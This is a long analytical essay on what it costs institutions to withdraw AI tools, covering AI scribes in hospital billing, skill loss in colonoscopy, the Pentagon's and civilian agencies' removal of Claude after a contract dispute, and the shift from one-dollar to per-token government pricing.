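Insurers have made a more serious accusation about hospital stays. Wennberg and colleagues, who work with data from Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, found that a tenth of hospitals had increased the share of admissions they billed as complex from 46.8% to 59.8% in three years. In hospitals where diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth rose fastest, the rate went from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity admissions, but blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with a steep rise and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

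Transfusions are an imperfect check, because doctors treat many milder cases of anaemia with iron. The link to AI is weaker still, because the analysis relied on timing and press releases about AI purchases and didn't compare hospitals with and without AI. Software that searches records for billable diagnoses could also be responsible, and a hospital can buy that without buying a scribe. The same insurers' data company put the total cost of AI-enabled coding at $2.3 billion over three years, according to HFMA (2026), the hospital finance managers' association, but the evidence linking that figure to AI has the same weakness.

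Hospitals reject the accusation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls it "unsubstantiated" and attributes part of the growth in complex billing to older and sicker patients. The two sides seem closer in private. Caroline Pearson, the head of PHTI, told the health news site STAT that investors, insurers and hospitals at a PHTI workshop all accepted that scribes were raising billing levels (Trang, 2026). She acknowledged to Axios that good data for 2025, when scribes spread widely, was not yet available. GAO also considers the effect on total spending uncertain.

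Insurers have already started to respond. In October 2025, Cigna began paying many high-level visits at one level lower unless the notes clearly supported the charge. Dai and colleagues expect insurers to cut their base rates as well, which would leave hospitals that adopted scribes late with the lower rates but none of the early gains. Those rates would assume thorough notes, so a hospital that gave up its scribe would earn less at each billing level and, with shorter notes, would also bill at lower levels. Its loss could continue for as long as other hospitals kept their scribes.

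But much of the revenue the hospital lost would stay with insurers, employers and patients. Withdrawal could also spare some patients an unexpected bill, since the NIHCM interview raises the possibility that a scribe could turn a free preventive check-up into a visit the patient has to pay for. The loss to society would be the care that patients missed because their records were incomplete, which nobody has measured. A hospital deciding whether to switch off a faulty scribe would still count all the lost revenue as its own loss.

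### What happens when a scribe goes away

There is little direct evidence about withdrawal. The Wisconsin trial only moved clinicians from no scribe to a scribe, and the larger studies compared clinicians before and after they gained one. Drug researchers sometimes test withdrawal by randomly stopping a medicine for half of the patients who are doing well on it. A hospital could test scribes the same way by randomly choosing some volunteers to stop using them for a month and measuring how much time they lose and how quickly they readjust.

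Cleveland Clinic and Rome Health each changed AI scribe suppliers, which offers a little evidence, but only about replacing one scribe with another. Neither organisation showed how long a doctor's notes took in the weeks after the change.

In the UCLA trial, doctors who had an AI scribe available still wrote about 70% of their notes without it. At Wisconsin, after the hospital expanded the scribe to 556 clinicians, they used it for about 64% of eligible notes. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that most clinicians could probably keep working if the scribe were withdrawn overnight, though their work would take somewhat longer and tire them more.

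Clinicians might not easily get back the help they had before AI scribes. Wisconsin used to pay for human scribes, who listened to appointments remotely and wrote the notes. Since the AI arrived, the number of clinicians with a human scribe has fallen from 250 to 35, saving $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who gave one up. The hospital has also cut $2 million from its budget because of those savings. If it withdrew the AI scribe now, the 215 clinicians who gave up a human scribe would have to write their own notes until the hospital found the money and hired people again. The original trial didn't measure this loss when it compared AI with no AI, because the human service was still available when the trial began.

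### Could clinicians lose the skill?

The evidence that medical AI can erode skill comes mainly from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps (growths in the bowel) on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

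The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have become less attentive when working without the AI. They caution that an observational study can't rule out other causes, and that the result may not apply to less experienced doctors, who could be affected more.

Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that heavier workloads and fatigue could instead have lowered detection. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over many years. The patients in the two periods may have differed too, because the study did not randomly assign them to one period or the other.

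If using AI did cause the fall, that would be evidence against the prediction in *The enrichment paradox* that some regular practice preserves a skill. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period and still found fewer adenomas. They may have lost a habit of attention, which could return faster than a skill, but the study did not follow them long enough to show whether it did.

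Withdrawing AI scribes should be safer than withdrawing software that detects polyps. A colonoscopist has to notice a small shape in a moving image, and a missed polyp may not come to light for years. A doctor writing a note has just talked with the patient and can ask again. A doctor out of practice at writing notes is likely to write more slowly or leave out details, and colleagues can often see these problems. A scribe also works after the doctor has heard the patient, whereas polyp software points to places to look while the doctor is still searching.

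The risk is greater for doctors who are still learning. Trainees learn to organise a case partly by deciding what belongs in a note. In the five-centre study, 37 resident doctors (qualified doctors in specialist training) saved about 94 minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, far more than senior doctors. The group is too small for that figure to be reliable, and Rotenstein and colleagues call for separate research on how scribes affect residents' learning. If scribes were withdrawn, most of today's doctors would go back to writing notes the way they first learned, but residents who trained with a scribe could have to learn for the first time, unless their hospitals have them write some notes on their own.

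## What did it take to remove Claude from the Pentagon?

The Pentagon took 220 days to remove Claude, from the order of 27 February 2026 to its statement on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. It had planned to take 181 days. Unlike in the studies of ambient scribes, a large institution took a tool away here, and it did so during a war. Because the Pentagon had other companies' models ready by the end, the case mainly tests how hard it is to replace a supplier.

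There is little evidence on what the removal cost. Officials have discussed it publicly several times without giving a dollar figure, and most accounts of lost work come from staff and contractors who spoke anonymously in the first few weeks.

### Two limits that Anthropic would not drop

Anthropic supplied its models under a usage policy, contract terms that list what customers may not do. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. The two sides agreed on these facts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

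The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in autumn 2025 while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing rules.

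The Pentagon objected to a company having any say in the matter. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would bar it as a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

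Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has since presented the dispute as a supply problem. In November he told CNBC that weapons makers supply the department, so a model whose terms forbid weapons work puts that supply at risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained about bans on "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which go further than the two limits at issue in February. Some of these broader bans are probably new. Rules Anthropic announced on 8 October bar customers from using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

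Anthropic could do little to enforce its limits on the versions of Claude that the Pentagon ran, because it could not see how staff used them or step in. The Pentagon therefore faced little risk that Anthropic would cut it off in the middle of an operation, and it could decide for itself when to stop running Claude.

Anthropic refused the terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets it exclude a supplier from its systems and contracts, and set a six-month deadline. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The courts have since disagreed about whether the government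 acted lawfully. The department finished 39 days after Hegseth's deadline of 27 August and 33 days after the information officer's deadline of 2 September.

### What the removal cost

The source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing another model was the easy part. The department also had to find every place Claude was in use. It ordered contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic's products, because many had built Claude into what they sold to the military. It then had to handle the transition separately for each use.

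The table sorts the reported costs by the terms of the switch-off formula, C = T + L × D + H. Every row except the last comes from the Reuters report that Air Force Times carried in March.

| Part of the cost | Reported item | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transition work (T) | Certifying a replacement for an existing system, 12 to 18 months | Forecast by a named contractor, Joe Saunders |
| Transition work (T) | Rebuilding parts of Maven around another model | One anonymous source |
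| Lost output (L × D) | Agents that developers had built to search large amounts of data | Anonymous accounts |
| Lost output (L × D) | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Several anonymous accounts |
| Lost output (L × D) | Searching large datasets by hand in Excel | One anonymous official |
| Lost output (L × D) | Learning which of the new model's answers to distrust | Forecast by a named researcher, Lauren Kahn |

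These date from the first weeks of the removal, so they describe what people expected to lose or had just lost. None is a measurement, and they don't include the number of agents developers abandoned or the hours staff spent in Excel.

Saunders's forecast was plausible but turned out to be too long for the department as a whole. Anthropic's clearance to support classified projects took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But Anthropic was new to such work then, and in 2026 the Pentagon already had contracts with its rivals and could put their models into platforms it had approved. Officials may also have accepted more risk to go faster. If so, they reduced T by increasing the possible harm, H, and that harm would become visible only if a replacement failed. There is no public evidence on this either way.

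It isn't clear who paid for the work on Maven. Palantir, which holds Maven-related contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion, may have rebuilt the software at its own expense or billed the government. Other contractors had to make similar changes. They still risk legal trouble and disruption if they rely on Anthropic's models in government work, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. So the department's own bill, even if published, would cover only part of T.

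The formula also leaves out the supplier's losses. Anthropic told an appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company still went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, so the Pentagon's ban did not cripple it.

Developers' frustration at losing Claude Code is weak evidence about L. A senior official who described it also thought they shouldn't have relied on a single tool, and they may have found another programming assistant within weeks. The Excel story is stronger evidence, because those staff went from asking a model a question to searching the data themselves. But it is one official's description of some cases, with no indication of how long they lasted.

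A test by the evaluation firm Vals AI gives some support to Kahn's warning about unfamiliar mistakes. Vals asked models to identify military targets in satellite photographs of a school next to a military compound in Iran. NDTV reported that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. The test shows that two companies' models can make very different errors on the same picture. Vals tested recent models that are probably not the ones in Maven, so we can't tell from this test whether the change made Maven safer.

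None of these accounts describes an operation that failed or a person who was harmed because Claude was removed. Such a case could have been kept secret, or Claude may have stayed in use until the department had a good substitute.

### When did Claude leave Maven?

On 10 September, Michael said that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Vincent reported that about 90% of the whole migration was done and that Michael expected the department to finish by the end of the month. On 5 October, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and a spokesperson told MeriTalk the same.

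The BBC had asked because several people told it that Claude was still in wide use. Its report, republished by MyJoyOnline, said staff had used Claude as recently as the previous week for research, intelligence analysis and operations against Iran. Several sources said Claude was part of Maven. Six days after the department's statement, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, gave a third account on television. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reported him as saying that Claude had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations.

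These accounts are mostly compatible. If the department had moved 90% of its classified work by 10 September, a tenth was still running on Claude, and the BBC's sources may have seen that part. Michael didn't say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or tasks, so the remaining tenth could have been heavily used.

The accounts of Maven are harder to reconcile. On 8 June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). If Michael was right, Palantir must have moved Maven off Claude soon after, or before the tests on other systems had finished. Palantir may have moved its own workflows by the summer while some analysts kept using tools they had built on Claude. Sankar said users who build applications pick their own models, which makes this plausible.

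Each speaker had a reason to slant his account. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and wrote the memo that justified the designation, so a quick and painless removal would vindicate him. Sankar's company, Palantir, doesn't make AI models. He explained in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of the interview that its business is deploying other companies' models safely, and he credited its commercial growth to customers' ability to switch between them. A painful switch at the Pentagon would have made Palantir look bad to customers.

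The BBC's sources were former defence officials and contractors who had worked closely with the Pentagon on AI. The former officials may have known about current use only secondhand, and some contractors may have wanted Claude back. But there were several sources, and the department responded by announcing that use had ended, without disputing that it had recently continued. Staff were probably still using Claude for real work in late September, though it is less certain that they were using it inside Maven.

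Sankar's claim that removing Claude had no operational effect is therefore hard to test. If Claude ran alongside its replacements until a week or two before he spoke, nobody had yet had time to see how operations would go without it.

The removal may not be complete. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities", and ruled out supply chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses. That claim is narrower than the October statement and leaves room for work such as cyber defence. In May, Michael had said that the government was dealing separately with Anthropic's Mythos model because it is good at finding and fixing software flaws. The March memo also allowed exemptions. The 220 days therefore covers only Claude's removal from military operations.

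### What made the removal faster

Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Google and xAI also signed contracts, and by October Sankar could add open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run. But the models were not usable immediately. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving work in the Iran operations off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

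The Pentagon's limited use of Claude also made it easier to remove. Kahn described Claude in March as more like a chatbot than an agent acting on its own. It sat on top of existing software, appeared only in certain places and had no connection to weapons. A replacement therefore had to summarise and search well, but the department didn't have to trust it to operate equipment, which would have taken much longer to test.

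The Pentagon kept using Claude while it prepared replacements. It required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. As a hypothetical example of what an overlap can save, suppose 5,000 analysts would each lose an hour a day without a language model, at a labour cost of $60 an hour. If the department switched the model off at once and needed 100 working days to install another, it would lose $30 million in output. If it kept the old model running until the new one was ready, and analysts then lost 15 minutes a day for 20 days while they adjusted, it would lose $1.5 million.

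Staff also knew the order came from the top. One official, who thought the change was wasteful, told Reuters that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". A civilian manager replacing a chatbot could not count on that much obedience.

The substitutes may have turned out better than users feared. The contractor who complained about Grok's inconsistent answers was speaking in March. In September, Michael said that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much more than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He was passing on other people's opinions, and he wanted the replacement to look good. But AI models can change a lot in six months, so he and the contractor could both have been right when they spoke.

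### What made it slower

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth set his deadline. The department was already using Claude to support operations, so it had to replace it while people depended on it for daily work. A former senior defence official told the BBC there had been concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools.

Many people also expected the order to lapse. Some Pentagon staff were preparing to go back to Claude once the two sides settled. Contractors had to choose between switching fully to another supplier and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

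Waiting to replace Claude was a reasonable bet for contractors. For example, if rebuilding a tool on another model would cost $1 million and there was a 40% chance that the government would drop the ban first, waiting would save $400,000 on average, provided there was no penalty for being late.

News from Washington sustained that hope. Immediately after the ban, the department was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and told the company "we are very close here". A federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August. Amodei met Trump twice at the White House in the week before the October statement, and Trump called him "great" after one of the meetings. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case it lost there, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

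Claude kept running until the department removed it, unlike a retired model, which stops working on a set date, so a unit that wasn't ready by the deadline could keep using it.

Kahn told the BBC that the length of the removal was a sign that such systems are "not just plug and play". She may well be right, but the delay alone doesn't prove it. Even if the engineering was easy, the department might have finished late because it was at war and many of its staff expected a settlement.

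### What a second supplier is worth

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake because troops would have been stuck with the only approved model even if it had fallen behind its rivals in quality.

Having four suppliers on contract did not protect the Pentagon while only one company's models ran in Maven. To be usable, a backup model has to be connected, approved and tested on the work staff are doing. Maintaining one costs money every year, because someone has to retest each workflow whenever the main or backup supplier updates its model. The expense is probably worth it for the few workflows an operation can't do without, but hardly worth it for a chatbot that drafts memos.

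The Pentagon still faced suppliers' limits after it had several suppliers. In July, OpenAI published principles under which its Pentagon contracts also bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The wording may give the department more room than Anthropic's terms did. But OpenAI's negotiators know that the department could now move to Google, xAI or a model it runs itself if the two fell out over those clauses.

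Removing Claude would have been much harder if the reason had been a dangerous fault instead of a contract dispute. Suppose the Pentagon had found in early March that Claude was corrupting intelligence summaries. It would have wanted the model off within hours, but there was no known substitute on its classified networks. It would have had to keep using a model it didn't trust or have analysts read everything themselves. By October it could have switched to other models running on the same systems, but that would have helped little against a weakness that all the companies' models share.

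### Why the case says little about working without AI

The Pentagon's use of AI grew while it was removing Claude, as the rising number of GenAI.mil users shows. Some staff went back to Excel, but the Pentagon never otherwise tried to do without AI.

Withdrawing AI altogether might be much more disruptive than replacing Claude, judging by Sankar's own figures. He said in one interview that replacing Claude had no operational effect, and also that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person with AI four hours. With 40-hour weeks, that is 4,000 hours of work against four. This is a supplier's claim, and it covers all the AI in the process, including the language model. It also doesn't account for how well anyone checks the result. But even if Sankar exaggerated the saving a hundredfold, the old method would still take ten times as much work.

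Returning to the old method would also take people who know it, and the Pentagon didn't have to find out how long hiring and training them would take. The Excel account, the closest evidence there is, contains no estimate of how much slower the work became.

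## What happened when civilian agencies lost Claude, and when cheap access ended?

Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude within a week of President Trump's order of 27 February 2026, while the Pentagon took 220 days. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regained access in early April. The one-dollar prices began to end in the autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic now charge agencies by usage, at large discounts, and agencies can still buy from all three main suppliers.

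The ban and the price changes test dependence in different ways. The ban made people stop using a tool that many of them had only just received. By the time the prices changed, some staff had used the tools for a year, and the suppliers could decide what to charge for continued use.

### Off within days

Trump's post told every agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but was unclear about which agencies had more time. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that the Pentagon got six months and most other agencies none. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported that the six months applied to any agency already using the technology. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reported that there were still no government-wide instructions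 after Anthropic sued in March, so agencies largely chose their own pace.

The same day, GSA removed Anthropic from its Multiple Award Schedule and from USAi, a platform where agencies test models from different companies (GSA, 2026). It also ended the one-dollar agreement, according to the law firm Taft's bulletin *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026).

HHS also disabled Claude on the day of the order, less than three months after giving it to all staff in December. Its deputy chief AI officer promised to preserve users' history. On Monday 2 March the department pointed staff to ChatGPT and Gemini, as Satter and Rozen reported for Reuters. The same day its AI office told technology chiefs in each division to start working out what else depended on Claude and what could replace it, but not to change anything yet.

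The State Department told staff on 2 March that its chatbot, StateChat, would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now". Employees who had built their own tools on Claude had until 6 March to move them to another approved model. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reported that the change moved the chatbot's knowledge cutoff back to May 2024, while an anonymous source said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had training data up to June 2025. The replacement would have no information about the November 2024 US election or later events unless a user supplied newer documents. That is a problem for diplomats, although a newer model could close the gap.

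Treasury had about 100 engineers using Anthropic's products, mainly Claude Code. In FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, a spokesman said they had moved "easily" to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and were testing Grok. He had good reason to call the switch easy, since the Treasury secretary had just used social media to announce the ban. But the claim is believable, because programmers can usually change assistants without rewriting the software they are working on.

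The table gives the time from Trump's order to each agency's announcement or deadline. Most of the data comes from the same FedScoop survey of agencies and from Satter and Rozen. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) entry comes from Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*.

| Agency | What it stopped using | Days after the order | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
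| GSA | Claude on its schedule and test platform | 0 | None named |
| HHS | Claude chat accounts for all staff | 0 | ChatGPT and Gemini |
| Office of Personnel Management | An early trial for summaries and drafting | "Shortly after" | None named |
| State | Claude as the model behind StateChat | 3, or 7 for staff's own tools | GPT-4.1 |
| Treasury | Mainly Claude Code | 3 | Codex and Gemini, with Grok on trial |
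| FCC | A pilot begun four days before the order | 12 | None named |
| NASA | Two chatbots, one of them still planned | Up to six months | None named |

This record probably overrepresents the easy cases, because agencies that had little to remove could answer reporters quickly. Veterans Affairs, Homeland Security, Energy, Labor and Interior did not respond to FedScoop's questions, and some of their uses went further than chat. VA's cybersecurity centre used Claude, through an Andesite AI product, to review possible incidents and carry out investigations. Customs and Border Protection used Anthropic as one of its suppliers for summarising documents. Nobody has published how long these uses took to change, or whether they changed at all before the ban lapsed.

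Agencies may not have known how much they used Claude either. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. Treasury's inventory didn't mention Claude, despite the 100 engineers. Agencies can also reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Palantir, and may list only the company they pay.

### Why the Pentagon needed so much longer

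The gap between a few days and 220 days comes partly from how the days were counted. The Pentagon's figure runs until the day it declared that all use had ended, while HHS's figure of zero runs only until it closed the chat accounts. HHS also had Claude inside Elsa, the FDA's assistant, which the FDA started moving to Gemini after the ban, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*. Counting until Elsa no longer used Claude would make HHS's figure longer, perhaps by weeks.

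Most of the gap still seems to come from how deeply each organisation used Claude. A new model's odd behaviour is only annoying in a chat, but somebody had to retest the automated steps that Maven's users and contractors had built on Claude. Civilian staff with custom tools had a smaller version of this problem, which may be why State gave them four more days than it gave StateChat.

Having another model ready also mattered. HHS staff could switch to ChatGPT or Gemini, which the department had already cleared. A source with direct knowledge of StateChat told FedScoop that the ban vindicated the State Department's decision to build it on several models. The Pentagon had no alternative on its classified networks in February. NASA's use seems light, with one centre piloting a tool for editing documents and explaining code and a second chatbot still in planning, but it wasn't clear that either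 had a replacement model. NASA planned to use the six months, which may reflect the lack of a substitute or simply a lack of urgency.

The Pentagon was also fighting a war, and its staff had reason to avoid an abrupt change, while civilian agencies could accept a few days of disruption. The personnel office had barely started using Claude, and its spokeswoman expected no effect on its work.

Contractors had more to do than agencies. Taft warned that companies with Claude embedded in their government work would have to rework internal tools, data pipelines and prompts for other models. It advised them to first find out where they used Claude, including inside products bought from other companies. Agencies' reports of quick switches don't include this work.

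The ban may also have led some staff to use AI where their agency couldn't see it. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved. An agency that closes an official account can't assume that its staff have stopped using the model. For HHS, which holds health data, hidden use might have been worse than keeping Claude for a few more weeks.

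### Getting Claude back

A federal judge blocked the order on 26 March. GSA then put Anthropic back on its schedule and said it would offer Claude in its own chatbot. *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (Swift, 2026) reported on 6 April that agencies were telling staff they could log in again. Emails to HHS employees said their earlier conversations and data were back too, according to TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'* (2026).

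HHS staff therefore lost Claude for a little over five weeks. Within hours of the order, the department chose to keep their history, so they could pick up old projects without starting again. Storing the files for five weeks would have cost little. If HHS had deleted them, staff would have lost that work permanently.

The court's order covered 17 agencies, according to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*, but not the FCC. The commission had cancelled its pilot after 16 days and resumed it only in July, under an 85-day contract for $1. The FCC's chairman had said in March that Anthropic "made mistakes" in its dealings with the Pentagon, so the delay may have been political as well as legal.

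The ruling let agencies use Claude again but didn't require them to. An agency that had moved a shared tool to another model would have had to redo the work to switch back. A short ban can therefore permanently shift business to other suppliers, even if the banned supplier wins in court. Anthropic says its weekly government users have grown eightfold since February, which suggests it made up the loss elsewhere.

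A second ban would probably take longer to carry out. According to Anthropic, a federal security team used its Mythos model to find and fix a flaw that could have let an attacker take over a critical system, about a month after a human tester had missed it. The company also made a government version of Claude with coding and agentic features generally available on 30 September. Anthropic chose these examples to impress buyers, but replacing Claude in this kind of work would require far more testing than replacing a drafting aid.

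### From a dollar a year to paying by the token

The three main offers priced at one dollar or less were due to end on 30 September 2026. OpenAI was the first to reach a new agreement with GSA, which took effect on 1 October. It gives agencies half off token prices for 27 months, with no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment.

Anthropic needed more time, so it kept its old price for another month, to 31 October, according to Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. Four days before that price expired, GSA announced a 40% discount on tokens until January 2029, also without a minimum purchase. Google extended its $0.47 offer to 15 November, and GSA's price list now shows it running to February 2027. Perplexity still charges $0.25 per agency and xAI $0.42, both until March 2027.

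A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Under per-token billing, an agency pays for the text its staff send to the model and the text the model produces, so the bill depends on how many people use the model, how long their documents are and how many steps each task takes. A flat price stays the same regardless of use.

A hypothetical agency with 10,000 staff pays $5 per million tokens. A short question and its answer might use 2,000 tokens, which costs one cent. An employee who asks five such questions on each of 20 working days costs $1 a month. An AI agent working through a long task costs much more, because at each step the software typically resends the record of everything done so far. A task of 50 steps that average 100,000 tokens each uses five million tokens, or $25. Running one every working day costs $500 a month.

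If 9,900 of the staff ask short questions and 100 run agents, the agency pays $59,900 a month, and 1% of its staff account for more than four-fifths of the bill. If another 100 people start running agents, the bill rises to about $110,000. The agency's headcount hasn't changed, and neither has the price. Under the old deal it would have paid $1 for the year. (Real suppliers usually charge different rates for text sent, text produced and text sent again, which makes forecasting harder still.)

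*GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Forrester analyst Tracy Woo, who warns that "a small group of power users can drive a disproportionate share of costs". Gartner, a research firm, complains that suppliers are not transparent about how they count and bill tokens. Federal budgeting starts so early that agencies would have had to predict in early 2025 how much they would use AI agents in late 2026.

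The discount fixes a percentage off the list price for more than two years, but an agency's bill can still rise. A supplier may charge more per token for its next model, and a model that writes longer answers uses more tokens for the same question. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly. A limit controls the bill, but an agency that reaches it in August must find more money or cut off staff access until the new fiscal year starts in October. Heavy users, who would find it hardest to go back to working without the model, might lose access first.

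Per-token billing does make it easier for an agency to leave a supplier. With no minimum charge, the agency can stop using the supplier's model and owe nothing more. It can also keep a second supplier's model available and pay only for occasional tests.

### Did cheap access lock agencies in?

Procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman had warned in a March 2026 paper that the one-dollar prices would weaken the government's position. She compared them to loss leaders, products that shops sell below cost to bring customers in. Federal procurement rules describe a similar practice called "buying in", in which a company offers a price below cost and expects to make up the loss later, for instance through overpriced follow-on contracts.

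She argues that a price near zero lets an agency adopt a tool without asking what it will cost over several years. While the offer lasts, in her view, behavioural lock-in develops and staff lose some of their ability to work without the tool, so changing supplier costs more than the price of a new licence. The supplier knows this, so an agency's threat to leave counts for less at renewal than it did at the start. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in a passage quoted by FedScoop.

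She concluded that agencies should secure their exit rights before adoption. She also proposed binding prices for the period after the promotion, limits on pilots, and public disclosure of the long-term terms. Few of those terms were public in the summer. The reseller's page for ChatGPT listed tiers based on the number of users, and its page for Claude had no information about renewal. Both suppliers have since switched to charging by the token.

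OpenAI offered a 50% discount and Anthropic offered 40%, neither with a minimum spend, and Google kept charging 47 cents. These terms are evidence against the strong form of the argument that the government had lost its leverage, since one would then expect high prices or long commitments. The ban is also evidence against it, because it showed that some agencies could leave a supplier in days when they had to.

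But the size of the discounts doesn't settle the question, because each supplier sets its own list price and large commercial customers often negotiate discounts too. Anthropic estimates that its agreement will save the government $1 billion. If that is 40% of the list price, federal, state and local bodies would buy $2.5 billion of Claude at list price and pay $1.5 billion for it by January 2029. The estimate is a supplier's projection and may include other savings, but it fits Tillipman's warning that the real costs would come later. Google may take the same step in February.

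The government also kept buying from all three, which fits both explanations. Agencies may have been unable to drop any of them, or GSA may have had no reason to, since keeping three rivals on one schedule gives each a reason to hold its price down. GSA's bargaining power seems to have come mostly from that competition. Anthropic also had a reason to be generous while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, because it wanted to keep its civilian customers.

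HHS offers the best evidence for Tillipman's argument. In October, with the Claude offer about to end, it announced that it would give Anthropic a contract without competition. It argued in its public notice that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summaries, data-analysis workflows, application access and administrative controls. Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She also found the reasoning circular, since it amounted to saying that only Anthropic could supply Claude.

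HHS later said the award would be a six-month bridge "to maintain continuity" while it arranged a longer contract, according to FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*. David Timm, a lawyer who specialises in government contract disputes, pointed out that HHS had already gone without Claude during the ban and been "able to muddle through", presumably with other models. That weakens the department's claim that it could not do without Claude.

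The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because HHS had used Claude for under three months when the ban came and for more than six further months by October. Its staff may have become more dependent in between, as the theory predicts. The department could also have wanted to avoid a rushed procurement. That would be poor planning rather than lock-in to Claude in particular, since it had known the end date for a year and had already received an extra month. Either way, nobody at HHS had prepared an alternative that managers were willing to use on the day the offer ended, and Anthropic would have known it.

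A better test is now under way, because until February an agency can use Gemini for $0.47 a year or pay for every token of ChatGPT and Claude. Agencies with tight budgets and light needs are likely to move towards Gemini. If they instead pay much more to keep the models their staff know, that would support Tillipman's argument, unless those models are also clearly better at the work. GSA could check this by publishing usage of each supplier's models before and after October, adjusted for the type of task.

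### Contract terms that are meant to keep exit possible

OMB's memorandum M-25-22, the administration's guidance on buying AI, asks agencies to avoid costly dependence on a single supplier and to pay attention to data portability, the ability to take their data elsewhere in a usable form. The memorandum doesn't bind suppliers, so agencies have to write these terms into each contract, which is hard for an office buying a standard product for a dollar.

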